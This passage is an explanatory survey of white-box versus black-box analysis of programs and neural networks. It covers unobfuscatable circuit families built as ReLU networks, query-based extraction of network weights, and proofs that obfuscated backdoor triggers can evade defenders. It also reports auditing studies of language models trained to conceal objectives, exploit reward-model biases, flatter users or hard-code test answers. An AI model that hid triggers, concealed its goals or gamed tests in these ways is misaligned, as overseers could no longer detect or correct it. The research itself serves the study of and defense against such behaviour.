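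Writing the description of D_y takes no computation, because only the bits that give the constants depend on y, and each depends on a single bit of y. Fixing the other bits of P's input would therefore give an AC0 circuit for parity, which is impossible. So K cannot exist, and P must give the same answer for all circuits with a given number of inputs.

The same method works whenever general circuits can compute something that the analysts can't. It also covers analysts with two layers of majority gates, and analysts with d − 1 layers of AND and OR gates when the circuits they read have d layers.

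These analysts can't even decide whether a circuit outputs 0 on the all-zero input, which a querier can do with one query. They learn nothing from the code because they can't run it, but the extractor for an unobfuscatable circuit runs the code about once per gate.

Chapman and Williams show that, under mild conditions, the hypothesis is true if the analysts can't evaluate the circuits they read and false if they can decide satisfiability. Efficient randomized algorithms can evaluate every circuit but probably can't decide satisfiability, so neither result settles the original hypothesis.

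A nondeterministic circuit has extra inputs and accepts x if some setting of them makes it output 1, so evaluating it already means solving a satisfiability problem. With polynomial-size circuits as analysts, the Black-Box Hypothesis for nondeterministic circuits holds if and only if some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits. Chapman and Williams also derive from the 2017 theorem that, for ordinary circuits, the hypothesis holds for symmetric properties if and only if satisfiability has no polynomial-size circuits.

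The hypothesis is false for some simple kinds of code. Impagliazzo and colleagues give the example of read-once branching programs, which are flowcharts that test one input bit at each step and never test the same bit twice on any path. Such a program accepts some input exactly when a path leads from the start to an accepting end, and anyone who has the flowchart can quickly check whether one exists. Someone who can only query the program may need exponentially many queries to find out whether it accepts any input.

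### Search problems that stay hard with the code

In a search problem, the answer is an object instead of a yes or no. Komargodski, Naor and Yogev (2017), in *White-Box vs. Black-Box Complexity of Search Problems*, studied search problems that always have a solution. One comes from Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees that every graph with 2^n vertices contains n/2 vertices that are all joined to each other or all unjoined. Finding them takes exponentially many queries. One might hope to find them faster when given a circuit that takes the names of two vertices and outputs whether an edge joins them.

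Komargodski and colleagues proved that having the circuit doesn't make the problem easy if collision-resistant hash functions exist. Such a function h shortens its input, so some inputs must share an output, but nobody can efficiently find two that do. For n = 400, the construction has three steps:

1. Choose a random-looking graph G with 2^100 vertices and a short description. Almost all such graphs contain no 200 vertices that are all joined or all unjoined.
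2. Choose a hash function h that shortens 400 bits to 100.
3. Define a graph with 2^400 vertices in which u and v are joined if G joins h(u) and h(v).

Suppose the solver finds 200 vertices of the large graph that are all joined to each other or all unjoined. If their hashes were all different, those hashes would be 200 vertices of G with the same property, and G has no such set. So two of the vertices must have the same hash, and the solver has found a collision.

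The circuit for the large graph openly contains the descriptions of G and h, with no obfuscator involved. Even the person who wrote the code doesn't know a solution. Using the same technique and a stronger assumption, Komargodski and colleagues also found a yes-or-no problem that stays hard even for someone who has the code. The problem is to distinguish graphs whose edges are spread very evenly from graphs that are far from having this property.

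They also proved, without any assumption, that some search problems are hard for queriers and easy for anyone with the code. The basic problem is to find a short program that agrees with f on a list of inputs longer than the program. As in the theorems about auxiliary input, anyone with short code for f already has such a program, but a querier can't write one if f is random. The full construction bounds the length of the answer by using a short commitment to the program and a short proof about it. It also accepts solutions to a second problem that is hard for queriers, so a solution always exists.

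There can be many valid answers, so a solution isn't a secret that the function determines.

When a search problem is guaranteed to have a solution, a querier is limited more by computing time than by information. Komargodski and colleagues show that a querier with unlimited computing power can always find a solution with a number of queries polynomial in the size of the code. For satisfiability, by contrast, the bound of q/2^n holds however much computing power the querier has.

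### Results from 2025 and 2026

The full Black-Box Hypothesis is still open. Buhrman, Patro and Speelman proposed a quantum version in which, for suitable properties, a quantum computer that has a circuit needs at least roughly as many steps to decide the property as it would need quantum queries without the circuit. Their conjecture covers only properties that don't become easier to decide when the function is known to have a small circuit. This condition doesn't always hold, because if a table of N bits is known to come from a small formula, a quantum algorithm can decide any property of it with about √N queries, although the computation between queries may take very long.

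*Fine-Grained Complexity via Quantum Natural Proofs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that two natural properties meet the condition: whether the number of ones in the table is odd, and whether ones are in the majority. Suppose a quantum algorithm could decide one of these properties unusually fast for every function with a small circuit. Someone could compare its answers with the correct ones, which take time proportional to N to compute. The answers would always match on tables of functions with small circuits, but would differ often enough on random tables to distinguish the two kinds of table. This would break pseudorandom functions that should be secure against quantum computers. The result supports using the conjecture for these properties, but it isn't evidence that the code itself gives no advantage.

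Impagliazzo and colleagues asked whether indistinguishability obfuscation could help to prove or disprove the Black-Box Hypothesis. It can help to prove the hypothesis for symmetric properties. In *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) combine a strong form of this obfuscation with the assumption that no proof system for propositional formulas has proofs almost as short as those of every other system. They derive from these that some problems in NP have no circuits of size 2^(n^o(1)), a bound larger than any polynomial.

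Satisfiability then has no polynomial-size circuits either, so by the equivalence above, the hypothesis holds for symmetric properties. The bound is too small to rule out every counterexample with a sensitive, simple input, because such a counterexample would only give satisfiability circuits of size 2^o(n), which can be much larger than 2^(n^o(1)).

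## The family written as a neural network

A neural network is a program whose code is its weights. Barak and colleagues stated their theorems for circuits, but a common type of network can compute the unobfuscatable function U = C#D#T exactly. Anyone who has the network's weights can find a secret that no efficient tester can learn from its answers alone.

Such a network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies the rectified linear function, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

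### Circuits with a fixed number of layers

The first step is to build a version of the family with only a few layers of threshold gates, which test whether a weighted sum of bits is large enough. Barak and colleagues show in Theorem 4.12 that if factoring Blum integers is hard, there is an unobfuscatable family of threshold circuits with polynomial size and a number of layers that doesn't grow with k. A Blum integer is a product of two different primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 21 = 3 × 7. The theorem also holds if the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption replaces the factoring assumption.

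C and T only compare their input with α and output a stored string, which takes a few layers. Most of D's computation is evaluating pseudorandom functions (PRFs), which it uses to encrypt, to decrypt and to replace coin tosses. Naor and Reingold had already built PRFs from constant-depth threshold circuits, so D has constant depth too. In Hom, for example, the circuit can decrypt both ciphertexts while it computes f_K′ of the query to get a new r. It then computes f_K(r) and XORs the result with the new bit. The longest path therefore runs through two PRFs in sequence, however large k is.

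*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota et al., 2022) cites a PRF that needs only four layers under the Diffie-Hellman assumption. With that PRF, U would need roughly a dozen layers.

### From threshold gates to ReLU units

Let s be the weighted sum of a gate's inputs minus the value it has to reach, so that the gate outputs 1 exactly when s ≥ 0. If the weights are whole numbers, s is a whole number too, and the gate computes

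ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s).

If s is 0 or more, this is (s + 1) − s = 1. If s is −1 or less, both terms are 0. Here are some gates in this form:

| Gate | s | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NOT y | −y | y = 1 gives s = −1, output 0 |
| y₁ AND y₂ | y₁ + y₂ − 2 | 1 and 1 give s = 0, output 1 |
| y₁ OR y₂ | y₁ + y₂ − 1 | 1 and 1 give s = 1, output 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Majority of three | y₁ + y₂ + y₃ − 2 | 1, 0 and 0 give s = −1, output 0 |

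*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) uses this formula to turn any threshold circuit into a ReLU network, one layer at a time. Each gate's output is exactly 0 or 1, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. The restriction to whole numbers is minor, because every threshold gate with m inputs has an equivalent whose weights are whole numbers of about m log m bits.

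Each gate needs two ReLU units and a subtraction. The next layer can do the subtraction in its weighted sums, so a circuit with a dozen layers of gates becomes a network with a dozen layers of units.

### Inputs that are not bits

A network accepts any numbers, while a circuit accepts only bits, and this could give a tester a shortcut. To recognize α, a threshold gate can weight each input by 1 where α has a 1 and by −1 where α has a 0, then check whether the sum reaches the number of ones in α. If all inputs are bits, only α passes. But suppose a tester enters 1,000 in the first position and zeros everywhere else. If α starts with 1, the sum is 1,000, which passes the check, and the network outputs β. If α starts with 0, the sum is −1,000 and the network outputs zeros. For k = 128, 128 such queries, one per position, reveal all of α.

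Chen and colleagues prevent this kind of shortcut with a technique by Daniely and Vardi, and a simple version of it works here. We represent the bit 1 by the number 1 and the bit 0 by −2. The network first applies two functions to each input t:

r(t) = ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t),

g(t) = ReLU(t + 2) − ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 1).

| t | −2 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
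| r(t) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g(t) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The function r turns most numbers into bits, and g is 1 wherever r gives a fraction. If f_i is the part of the network that computes the i-th output bit, the guarded network outputs

ReLU(f_i(r(t₁), …, r(t_n)) − g(t₁) − … − g(t_n)).

If some r(t_j) is a fraction, the network subtracts at least 1. Since f_i never exceeds 1, the output is 0. If every r(t_j) is a bit, a tester limited to sending bits could get the value of f_i from one query and then do the subtraction. Queries with arbitrary numbers therefore reveal nothing that queries with bits don't, so the proof that queries don't reveal the secret still holds.

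### Auditing the network

Suppose two auditors want to know whether the first part of a network ever outputs anything but zeros, and if so, on which input. The network computes U with k = 128, so its first part gives a nonzero output on α.

The first auditor can only test the network, so they have a negligible chance of finding α. They almost certainly see only zeros from the first part and wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

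The second auditor has the weights and proceeds as follows:

1. They write the network as a circuit of two-input gates that does exactly what the computer does when it runs the network, including any rounding.
2. They fix the selector so that the circuit computes C, and add a few gates that turn each input bit into the number 1 or −2.
3. They run the extractor on this circuit, with about one query to D per gate, and get α.
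4. They run the network on α and see that the first part outputs β.

The first step works because a computer stores each number with a fixed number of bits. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) describes such a conversion, but to a threshold circuit. The circuit represents numbers in two's complement, where the leftmost bit is 1 exactly when the number is negative. It can then compute ReLU easily, just by setting all the bits to 0 if the leftmost bit is 1.

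Scrambling the weights doesn't stop the second auditor. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extraction meets Distillation* that one can reorder the units of a hidden layer without changing what the network computes. One can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network's maker could even replace the whole network with one of a different shape. As long as the outputs on bit inputs stay the same, the extractor finds the same α, β and γ.

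### What the audit costs

A network with a million 8-bit weights, each used once per run, becomes a circuit of about 10^9 gates if we allow 1,000 gates per weight. That allowance covers multiplying the weight by a 16-bit number and adding the product to a running total, which takes several hundred two-input gates.

The auditor needs this circuit only as a list of gates to work through. They can answer the queries to D by running the network itself in ordinary arithmetic, which takes about a million multiplications per query. The whole audit takes about 10^9 × 10^6 = 10^15 multiplications, or 17 minutes at 10^12 per second. Running the circuit gate by gate for every query would take 10^18 gate evaluations, or 32 years at a billion per second.

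A network for U with 128-bit secrets may need more than a million weights, partly because B decrypts 128 ciphertexts side by side. The number of multiplications in the audit grows with the square of the number of weights. For 100 million weights, the audit takes 10^19 multiplications, or just under three hours at 10^15 per second.

### A hidden trigger without D

A network could behave normally on every input except α, where it does something harmful. Testing this network is as hopeless as testing U. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a similar bound, showing that m queries find a trigger with probability at most m·2^−n, where n is the length of the string a tester has to guess. In that proof, a trigger is a pair (x, π) with x = f(π) for a secret function f. Testers with a helper that computes f can choose any π, compute x and set off the trigger. Testing is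 therefore sufficient with that helper, whereas D doesn't help someone who can only test the network.

Without D, the weights may not reveal the trigger either. The designer can hide α with a point-function obfuscator, for example by storing only a hash of α, provided the rest of the network doesn't reveal it. Someone who reads the weights then can't tell whether the stored string is the hash of a real trigger or a random string that no input matches.

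According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), Christiano and colleagues proved a more general result in 2025: if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, there is no general defense against hidden triggers in polynomial-size circuits. Their proof assumes that someone deliberately designs and obfuscates the trigger, and critics may object that ordinary training doesn't do this.

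If the designer adds D to the network, the trigger becomes easy to find from any version of the weights. But a designer who wanted to hide the trigger wouldn't add D, and the auditor can't, because D contains α and β. So two networks can have the same trigger and look equally harmless to a tester, even though the trigger is easy to find from the weights of only one of them.

### Conditions for a guaranteed advantage

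The extractor for U guarantees that reading the code beats querying the function, however the code is written. This guarantee depends on four conditions:

- Queries don't reveal enough to write a program for the function.
- The secret depends only on the function.
- The function can operate on its own code, as U does through D, without revealing the secret to a querier.
- The program computes the function accurately enough.

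The network with a trigger but no D fails only the third. Ordinary trained networks may fail several.

Many questions about a trained network depend on more than the function it computes. For example, the weights of a particular unit can change without affecting any output. If users see only the network's top choice, even more can change, because doubling all the scores in the last layer or adding the same amount to each leaves the top choice the same. But whether any input makes the network give a certain answer depends only on the function, so an extractor could in principle find this out from any set of weights that computes the same function.

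Trained networks have no obvious counterpart to D. A network that recognizes handwritten digits might take images of 784 pixels and have two hidden layers of 64 units. At 8 bits per value, its 54,912 weights take up 439,296 bits, while an image takes up only 6,272. The network's code is therefore 70 times too long to be its own input, which was also the problem with the first version of D. Hom solves this by working on one gate at a time, but training a network to recognize digits wouldn't teach it to decrypt bits with a secret key and encrypt the result. A language model comes closer, since it can read a program and often predict what the program does. But the proof needs a function that can predict a program's output on a secret input without ever making a mistake that matters, and without helping anyone who can only query the function.

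It is hard to train a network to compute U accurately. A trillion random examples would almost certainly not include α, so a network trained on them would learn that C and T always output zeros, and its weights would contain nothing about γ. More generally, efficient training on examples of U is a form of learning by queries, and U can't be learned that way. The robust families described earlier tolerate many more errors, but their functions can't be learned from queries either. Someone who wants such a network has to build it by hand or start from a program for the function.

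An ordinary trained network computes some other function, and by definition it computes that function without error. Whether outsiders can learn the function from queries depends on the network.

### Recovering trained networks by queries

Researchers have recovered the weights of many small ReLU networks from queries alone. Their attacks rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. If a tester moves the input along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, where the graph bends. The bend gives information about that unit's weights.

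Take a network with one unit,

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1).

The unit switches at the point (0, 1), where 2·0 − 1 + 1 = 0. To measure the bend in a direction Δ, the tester takes a small step ε both ways and calculates

(f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)) / ε.

In the direction (1, 0), this gives 6. In the direction (0, 1), it gives 3, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. In the direction (1, 1), it gives 3. If the weights had the same sign, it would give 6 + 3 = 9, so they have opposite signs. The weights must be a positive multiple of either (2, −1) or (−2, 1). The attacker uses other queries to decide between these, works out the bias, and repeats the process for the other units. Once they know a whole layer, they can undo its effect and attack the next one.

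Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this method in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) to recover a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters. The attack took 2^21.5 queries (about three million) and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25 on any input.

The time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time and reported results for an image classifier with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. But those experiments assumed that the attacker already knew the weights except for their signs, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues point out in *Navigating the Deep* (2025). In practice, the earlier attacks couldn't get past the third layer. The equations from deeper bends often didn't determine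 all the weights, and attackers could mistake a unit in a deeper layer for one in the layer they were attacking.

Liu and colleagues solved both problems and carried out the first complete attack in polynomial time. They recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight units each. The recovered networks had a relative error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. Like the earlier attackers, they could send the network any numbers, saw its exact outputs, and knew how many layers and units it had.

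Attackers no longer need to know the network's shape in advance. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tries different layer sizes and looks for patterns that appear only when the guess is right. The attack recovered the shape and weights of a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units in 44 minutes, using about 2^23 (8.4 million) queries.

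Attacks are also possible when the network outputs only a label, such as "dog". In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made part of the label-only attack orders of magnitude faster and extended it to LeNet-5, a small network for images.

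Biswas and colleagues had less success with two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. Their copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs, even though parts of the attack used information from inside the networks.

Having the weights offers no guaranteed advantage for the small networks that attackers can copy exactly, because a tester can obtain equivalent weights. But a network with a billion parameters is 10,000 times as large as the one from 2020. A language model also accepts only words and word fragments from a fixed list, so a tester can't find the bends by taking tiny steps between inputs.

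### Networks that queries cannot recover

Chen and colleagues prove that no efficient method can recover every ReLU network of polynomial size and constant depth, under either of two standard cryptographic assumptions, decisional Diffie-Hellman or the hardness of learning with errors. This holds even if the method can query the network at any point and only has to produce a program whose average squared error on random inputs is below a small constant.

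Their proof writes a PRF as a ReLU network and adds a guard against inputs that aren't bits. A successful learner could predict the PRF at points it had never queried, which no efficient algorithm can do. With the four-layer PRF, the guarded network has six hidden layers. An efficient algorithm can learn any network with one hidden layer from queries. Under another cryptographic assumption, Chen and colleagues also show that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from random examples, but a learner who chooses the inputs might still succeed. Learning from queries becomes hard somewhere between one and six hidden layers, but the exact point is an open question.

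The successful attacks are consistent with this theorem because they depend on finding inputs at which units switch. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) studied units that are almost always on. A single such unit can stop a label-only attack, and finding an input at which it switches becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. They developed a way to recover its weights from the next layer instead.

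A unit that is almost always off is harder to notice because it usually doesn't affect the output. The 2026 attack by Ito and colleagues recovers every unit except those that are always or almost always off, and leaving these out hardly changes how often the copy agrees with the original. But in the network for U, the units that recognize α are almost always off. When all inputs represent bits, these units switch on only for α, and when inputs fall between bit values, the guard hides any effect the units might have. A tester could therefore copy every other unit in C perfectly and still have a copy that always outputs zeros.

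## What is known about trained networks

No known theorem shows that large trained networks are unobfuscatable, or that they can be learned from queries. Some theorems address related questions, and there are also experiments, mostly on language models in which researchers deliberately planted a secret.

### A game about hidden triggers

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when someone with a program's code can catch a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. They define a game between an attacker and a defender for any class of functions from n bits to one bit, such as small decision trees or polynomial-size circuits:

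1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a normal function f from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from the class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender has the complete code and must work out which case it is.

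The defender judges one input at a time. The attacker would have an easier task if the defender had to inspect the code without seeing any suspicious input. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that an attacker can plant flaws that no efficient inspector can detect, even with the model's full weights.

The attacker must commit to f before the trigger x\* is chosen at random. If the class consisted of the point functions and the attacker knew x\* from the start, they could make f output 1 only on x\* and f\* output 1 only on some other random string. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would almost always see a random point function and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, and could only guess which case they were in.

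With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension d of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but not otherwise. Their strategy is to collect random examples of the function's behavior, use them to predict what a function in the class should output on the suspicious input, and repeat this with new examples. If most predictions differ from the actual output, they flag the input.

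Each batch of examples has to be small enough to miss the inputs on which f and f\* differ. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, a batch of 200,000 examples misses all of these inputs with probability at least 80%. With enough repetitions, the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games. The defender only needs to run the code, so this strategy would work just as well for a querier.

### Between learnable and obfuscatable

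An efficient defender can use the same strategy whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples. Christiano and colleagues show that the reverse is false if programs may call a random oracle, because some classes can then be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. They conjecture that one-way functions would provide an example without the oracle.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense works for all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their proof, the attacker builds f by obfuscating a pseudorandom function with a key K and one-bit outputs. To build f\*, the attacker punctures the key at x\*, writes the opposite of the original output at x\* into the program, and obfuscates the result.

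Even with the code and the trigger, the defender can't do noticeably better than guess. Consider an intermediate program that contains the punctured key and the correct value. It computes the same function as f, so the obfuscator hides the difference between the two. Flipping the stored value turns this program into f\*. Nobody can detect that change either, because the correct value looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only the punctured key.

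Every efficiently learnable class is thus efficiently defendable, but classes rich enough to support this kind of obfuscation are not. Decision trees show how a defender can benefit from examining how a program reaches its answer. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. Christiano and colleagues' defender follows the suspicious input through the tree and flags it if the path is unusually long.

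Suppose inputs are uniformly random, trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−60. If the number of tests on the trigger's path is a in f and b in f\*, then every input that matches the trigger on the tested bits reaches the same two leaves. The functions therefore differ on at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of inputs, so a + b is at least 60 and one of the paths has at least 30 tests. The attacker chose f before the trigger existed, and a random input takes a path that long in f with probability at most 1,000 × 2^−30, or about one in a million, so the long path is almost certainly in f\*.

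This defense needs one run of the tree and no examples. But when inputs are uniformly random, an efficient algorithm can also learn decision trees from queries of its choice, so someone who can only query the tree could defend it too, with more work. Here, having the code saves time but doesn't reveal anything that queries can't.

For circuits with only logarithmically many layers, Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defense exists. One might watch each gate for combinations of inputs that rarely occur. Thomas Read found an example that defeats this idea. With four input bits, and with AND written as multiplication, it compares

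f = x₃x₄ and f\* = ((x₁ OR x₂x₄)x₂ OR x₃x₄)x₃.

They differ only on the input 1110. The example extends to any number of bits. On random inputs, every gate in f\* still receives each combination of its input values at least one time in eight, so no gate behaves unusually when the trigger arrives.

Christiano and colleagues study triggers as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and differently when they are absent. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction and more likely to produce networks that are hard to read in a looser sense. They also point out that people who train a network know more than its final weights. In their proof, anyone with the original key K could compute the correct value at x\* and see that the program outputs the opposite.

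### A bet that structure explains coincidences

If a network behaves surprisingly on more inputs than anyone could test, its weights may still contain a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states this idea as a mathematical conjecture. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's view that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

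The conjecture concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Every gate in a reversible circuit can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

If a circuit scrambles its input like a random permutation, P is extremely unlikely to hold by chance. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases is about 1,024, and the probability of none is about e^−1024, or roughly 10^−445. For general n, the probability is about e^(−2^n).

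Yet some circuits have the property for a simple reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

Sampling can't confirm that a circuit has P when n is large. If n = 100, each suitable input to a typical circuit has a 1 in 2^100 chance of violating P. A trillion tests would almost certainly find no violation, whether or not the circuit has P.

According to the conjecture, there is an efficient verifier V that reads a circuit together with an advice string, such that:

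- for every circuit with the property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The assumption is that the advice can identify the structure that explains P without having to prove P. If a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern, knowing this raises the estimated probability of P from e^(−2^n) to about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that satisfies P, so it will probably also accept some that don't.

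If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would give every unsatisfiable circuit a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Allowing mistakes on 1% of random circuits makes the conjecture much weaker. An earlier version used the property "always outputs 1", but the Alignment Research Center dropped it, partly because V could have run the circuit on a few random inputs instead of using the advice.

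The arithmetic assumes that deep random reversible circuits behave like random permutations. According to *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026), it is wide open whether any efficient observer could tell them apart. Proving that none can would imply P ≠ NP. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the computational no-coincidence conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, although someone might still find a verifier that works. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture would imply arbitrarily stronger versions.

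A trained network is also a kind of coincidence, because it makes far smaller errors on its training data than a network with random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain this from the network's internal structure, in a form that a computer can use even if people can't understand it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists flagging deceptive alignment among the uses ARC hopes for. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose confidence in the approach and change direction.

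Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists, whereas the extractor for U finds the secret quickly. For an obfuscated circuit, the advice might have to include the original source and the obfuscator's coin tosses, which nobody could work out from the obfuscated code.

### Auditing models with planted secrets

Researchers have tested what current tools can find in trained language models. They usually start with a model organism, a model they have fine-tuned (trained further) to have a secret that they know. Auditors who don't know the secret then look for it. Black-box methods use only the model's input and output text. One such method is prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. White-box methods read or change the model's activations, the numbers its units produce during a run.

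In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scores a model's answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered this objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to their success. Looking inside the model therefore helped, but a test with one model and access to its training data can't show how much the weights add on their own.

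*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of access on six models with three kinds of secret. Three models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another followed an instruction written in a simple code but never revealed what the instruction meant. The last two answered as if they knew the user's gender, female for one model and male for the other, but denied knowing it.

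A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It saw a single exchange, with or without the output of one tool, and guessed the secret. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling or having the audited model write the user's next message led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender. Almost no method worked for the secret words.

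Cywiński and colleagues tried two main white-box tools. The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that people can often name. Both helped the auditor, but less than prefilling did. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment. The tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings when applied to answers to ordinary questions, where the models did use their secrets. They gave almost no help when applied to the original models, before fine-tuning.

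An earlier draft had reported much better white-box results for the secret words. Cywiński and colleagues attributed these to the training data, which was all related to the secret and so left unrealistically clear traces in the activations. They then retrained the models on a mixture with ten times as much unrelated text as related text.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to compare auditing tools on more than a handful of models. They planted 14 behaviors in a 70-billion-parameter language model, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They trained each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behavior, and used two methods to teach the models not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

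An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, which makes 11,648 audits. It counted as successful if one of its ten final guesses described the behavior. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools were all black-box. Each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts:

- 58.0% when the audited model continued plain text outside the chat format;
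- 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages;
- 51.6% with prefilling.

Without the second model's help, the same three techniques were no better than chat.

The value of white-box tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model. For models trained on documents and with the weaker method of training against confessions, the five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool, which changes activations to make a model more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

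The results for individual behaviors are just as mixed. One group of models criticized AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words) and 15 with the best black-box tools. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped there, but when the model was made to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

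Sometimes a tool found the evidence but the agent missed its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. These success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent using it, and do not set a limit on what the activations contain.

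### The same ten queries, with and without a look inside

Black-box prompting has an advantage if a model can describe its own secret. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* with 720 small language models. Each model received ten facts and made a yes-or-no decision, for example about buying a car, by following a hidden decision tree that used one to four of those facts. Some models learned to explain their decisions correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and others were not trained to explain them.

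An AI agent saw the same ten randomly chosen decisions with each tool, then predicted the model's decisions on new cases. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Information given to the agent | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| With the model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| With relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
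| With the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model was the most helpful method when its answers were true, but slightly harmful when they weren't. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision, helped in all three groups. The logit lens and circuit tracing, which maps how features inside the network influence one another, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens mostly reflected which facts the model was processing and hardly reflected which ones its decision depended on.

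The agent couldn't choose its queries in this experiment. A querier who could change one fact at a time would soon find out which facts mattered, and rules this simple can be learned from queries. In the two groups without true explanations, the white-box advantage was about 10 percentage points when the agent had seen only three decisions, and it shrank as the agent saw more. As with the decision trees in the trigger game, white-box access reduced the number of queries needed but revealed nothing that queries couldn't.

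### Behaviors that nobody planted

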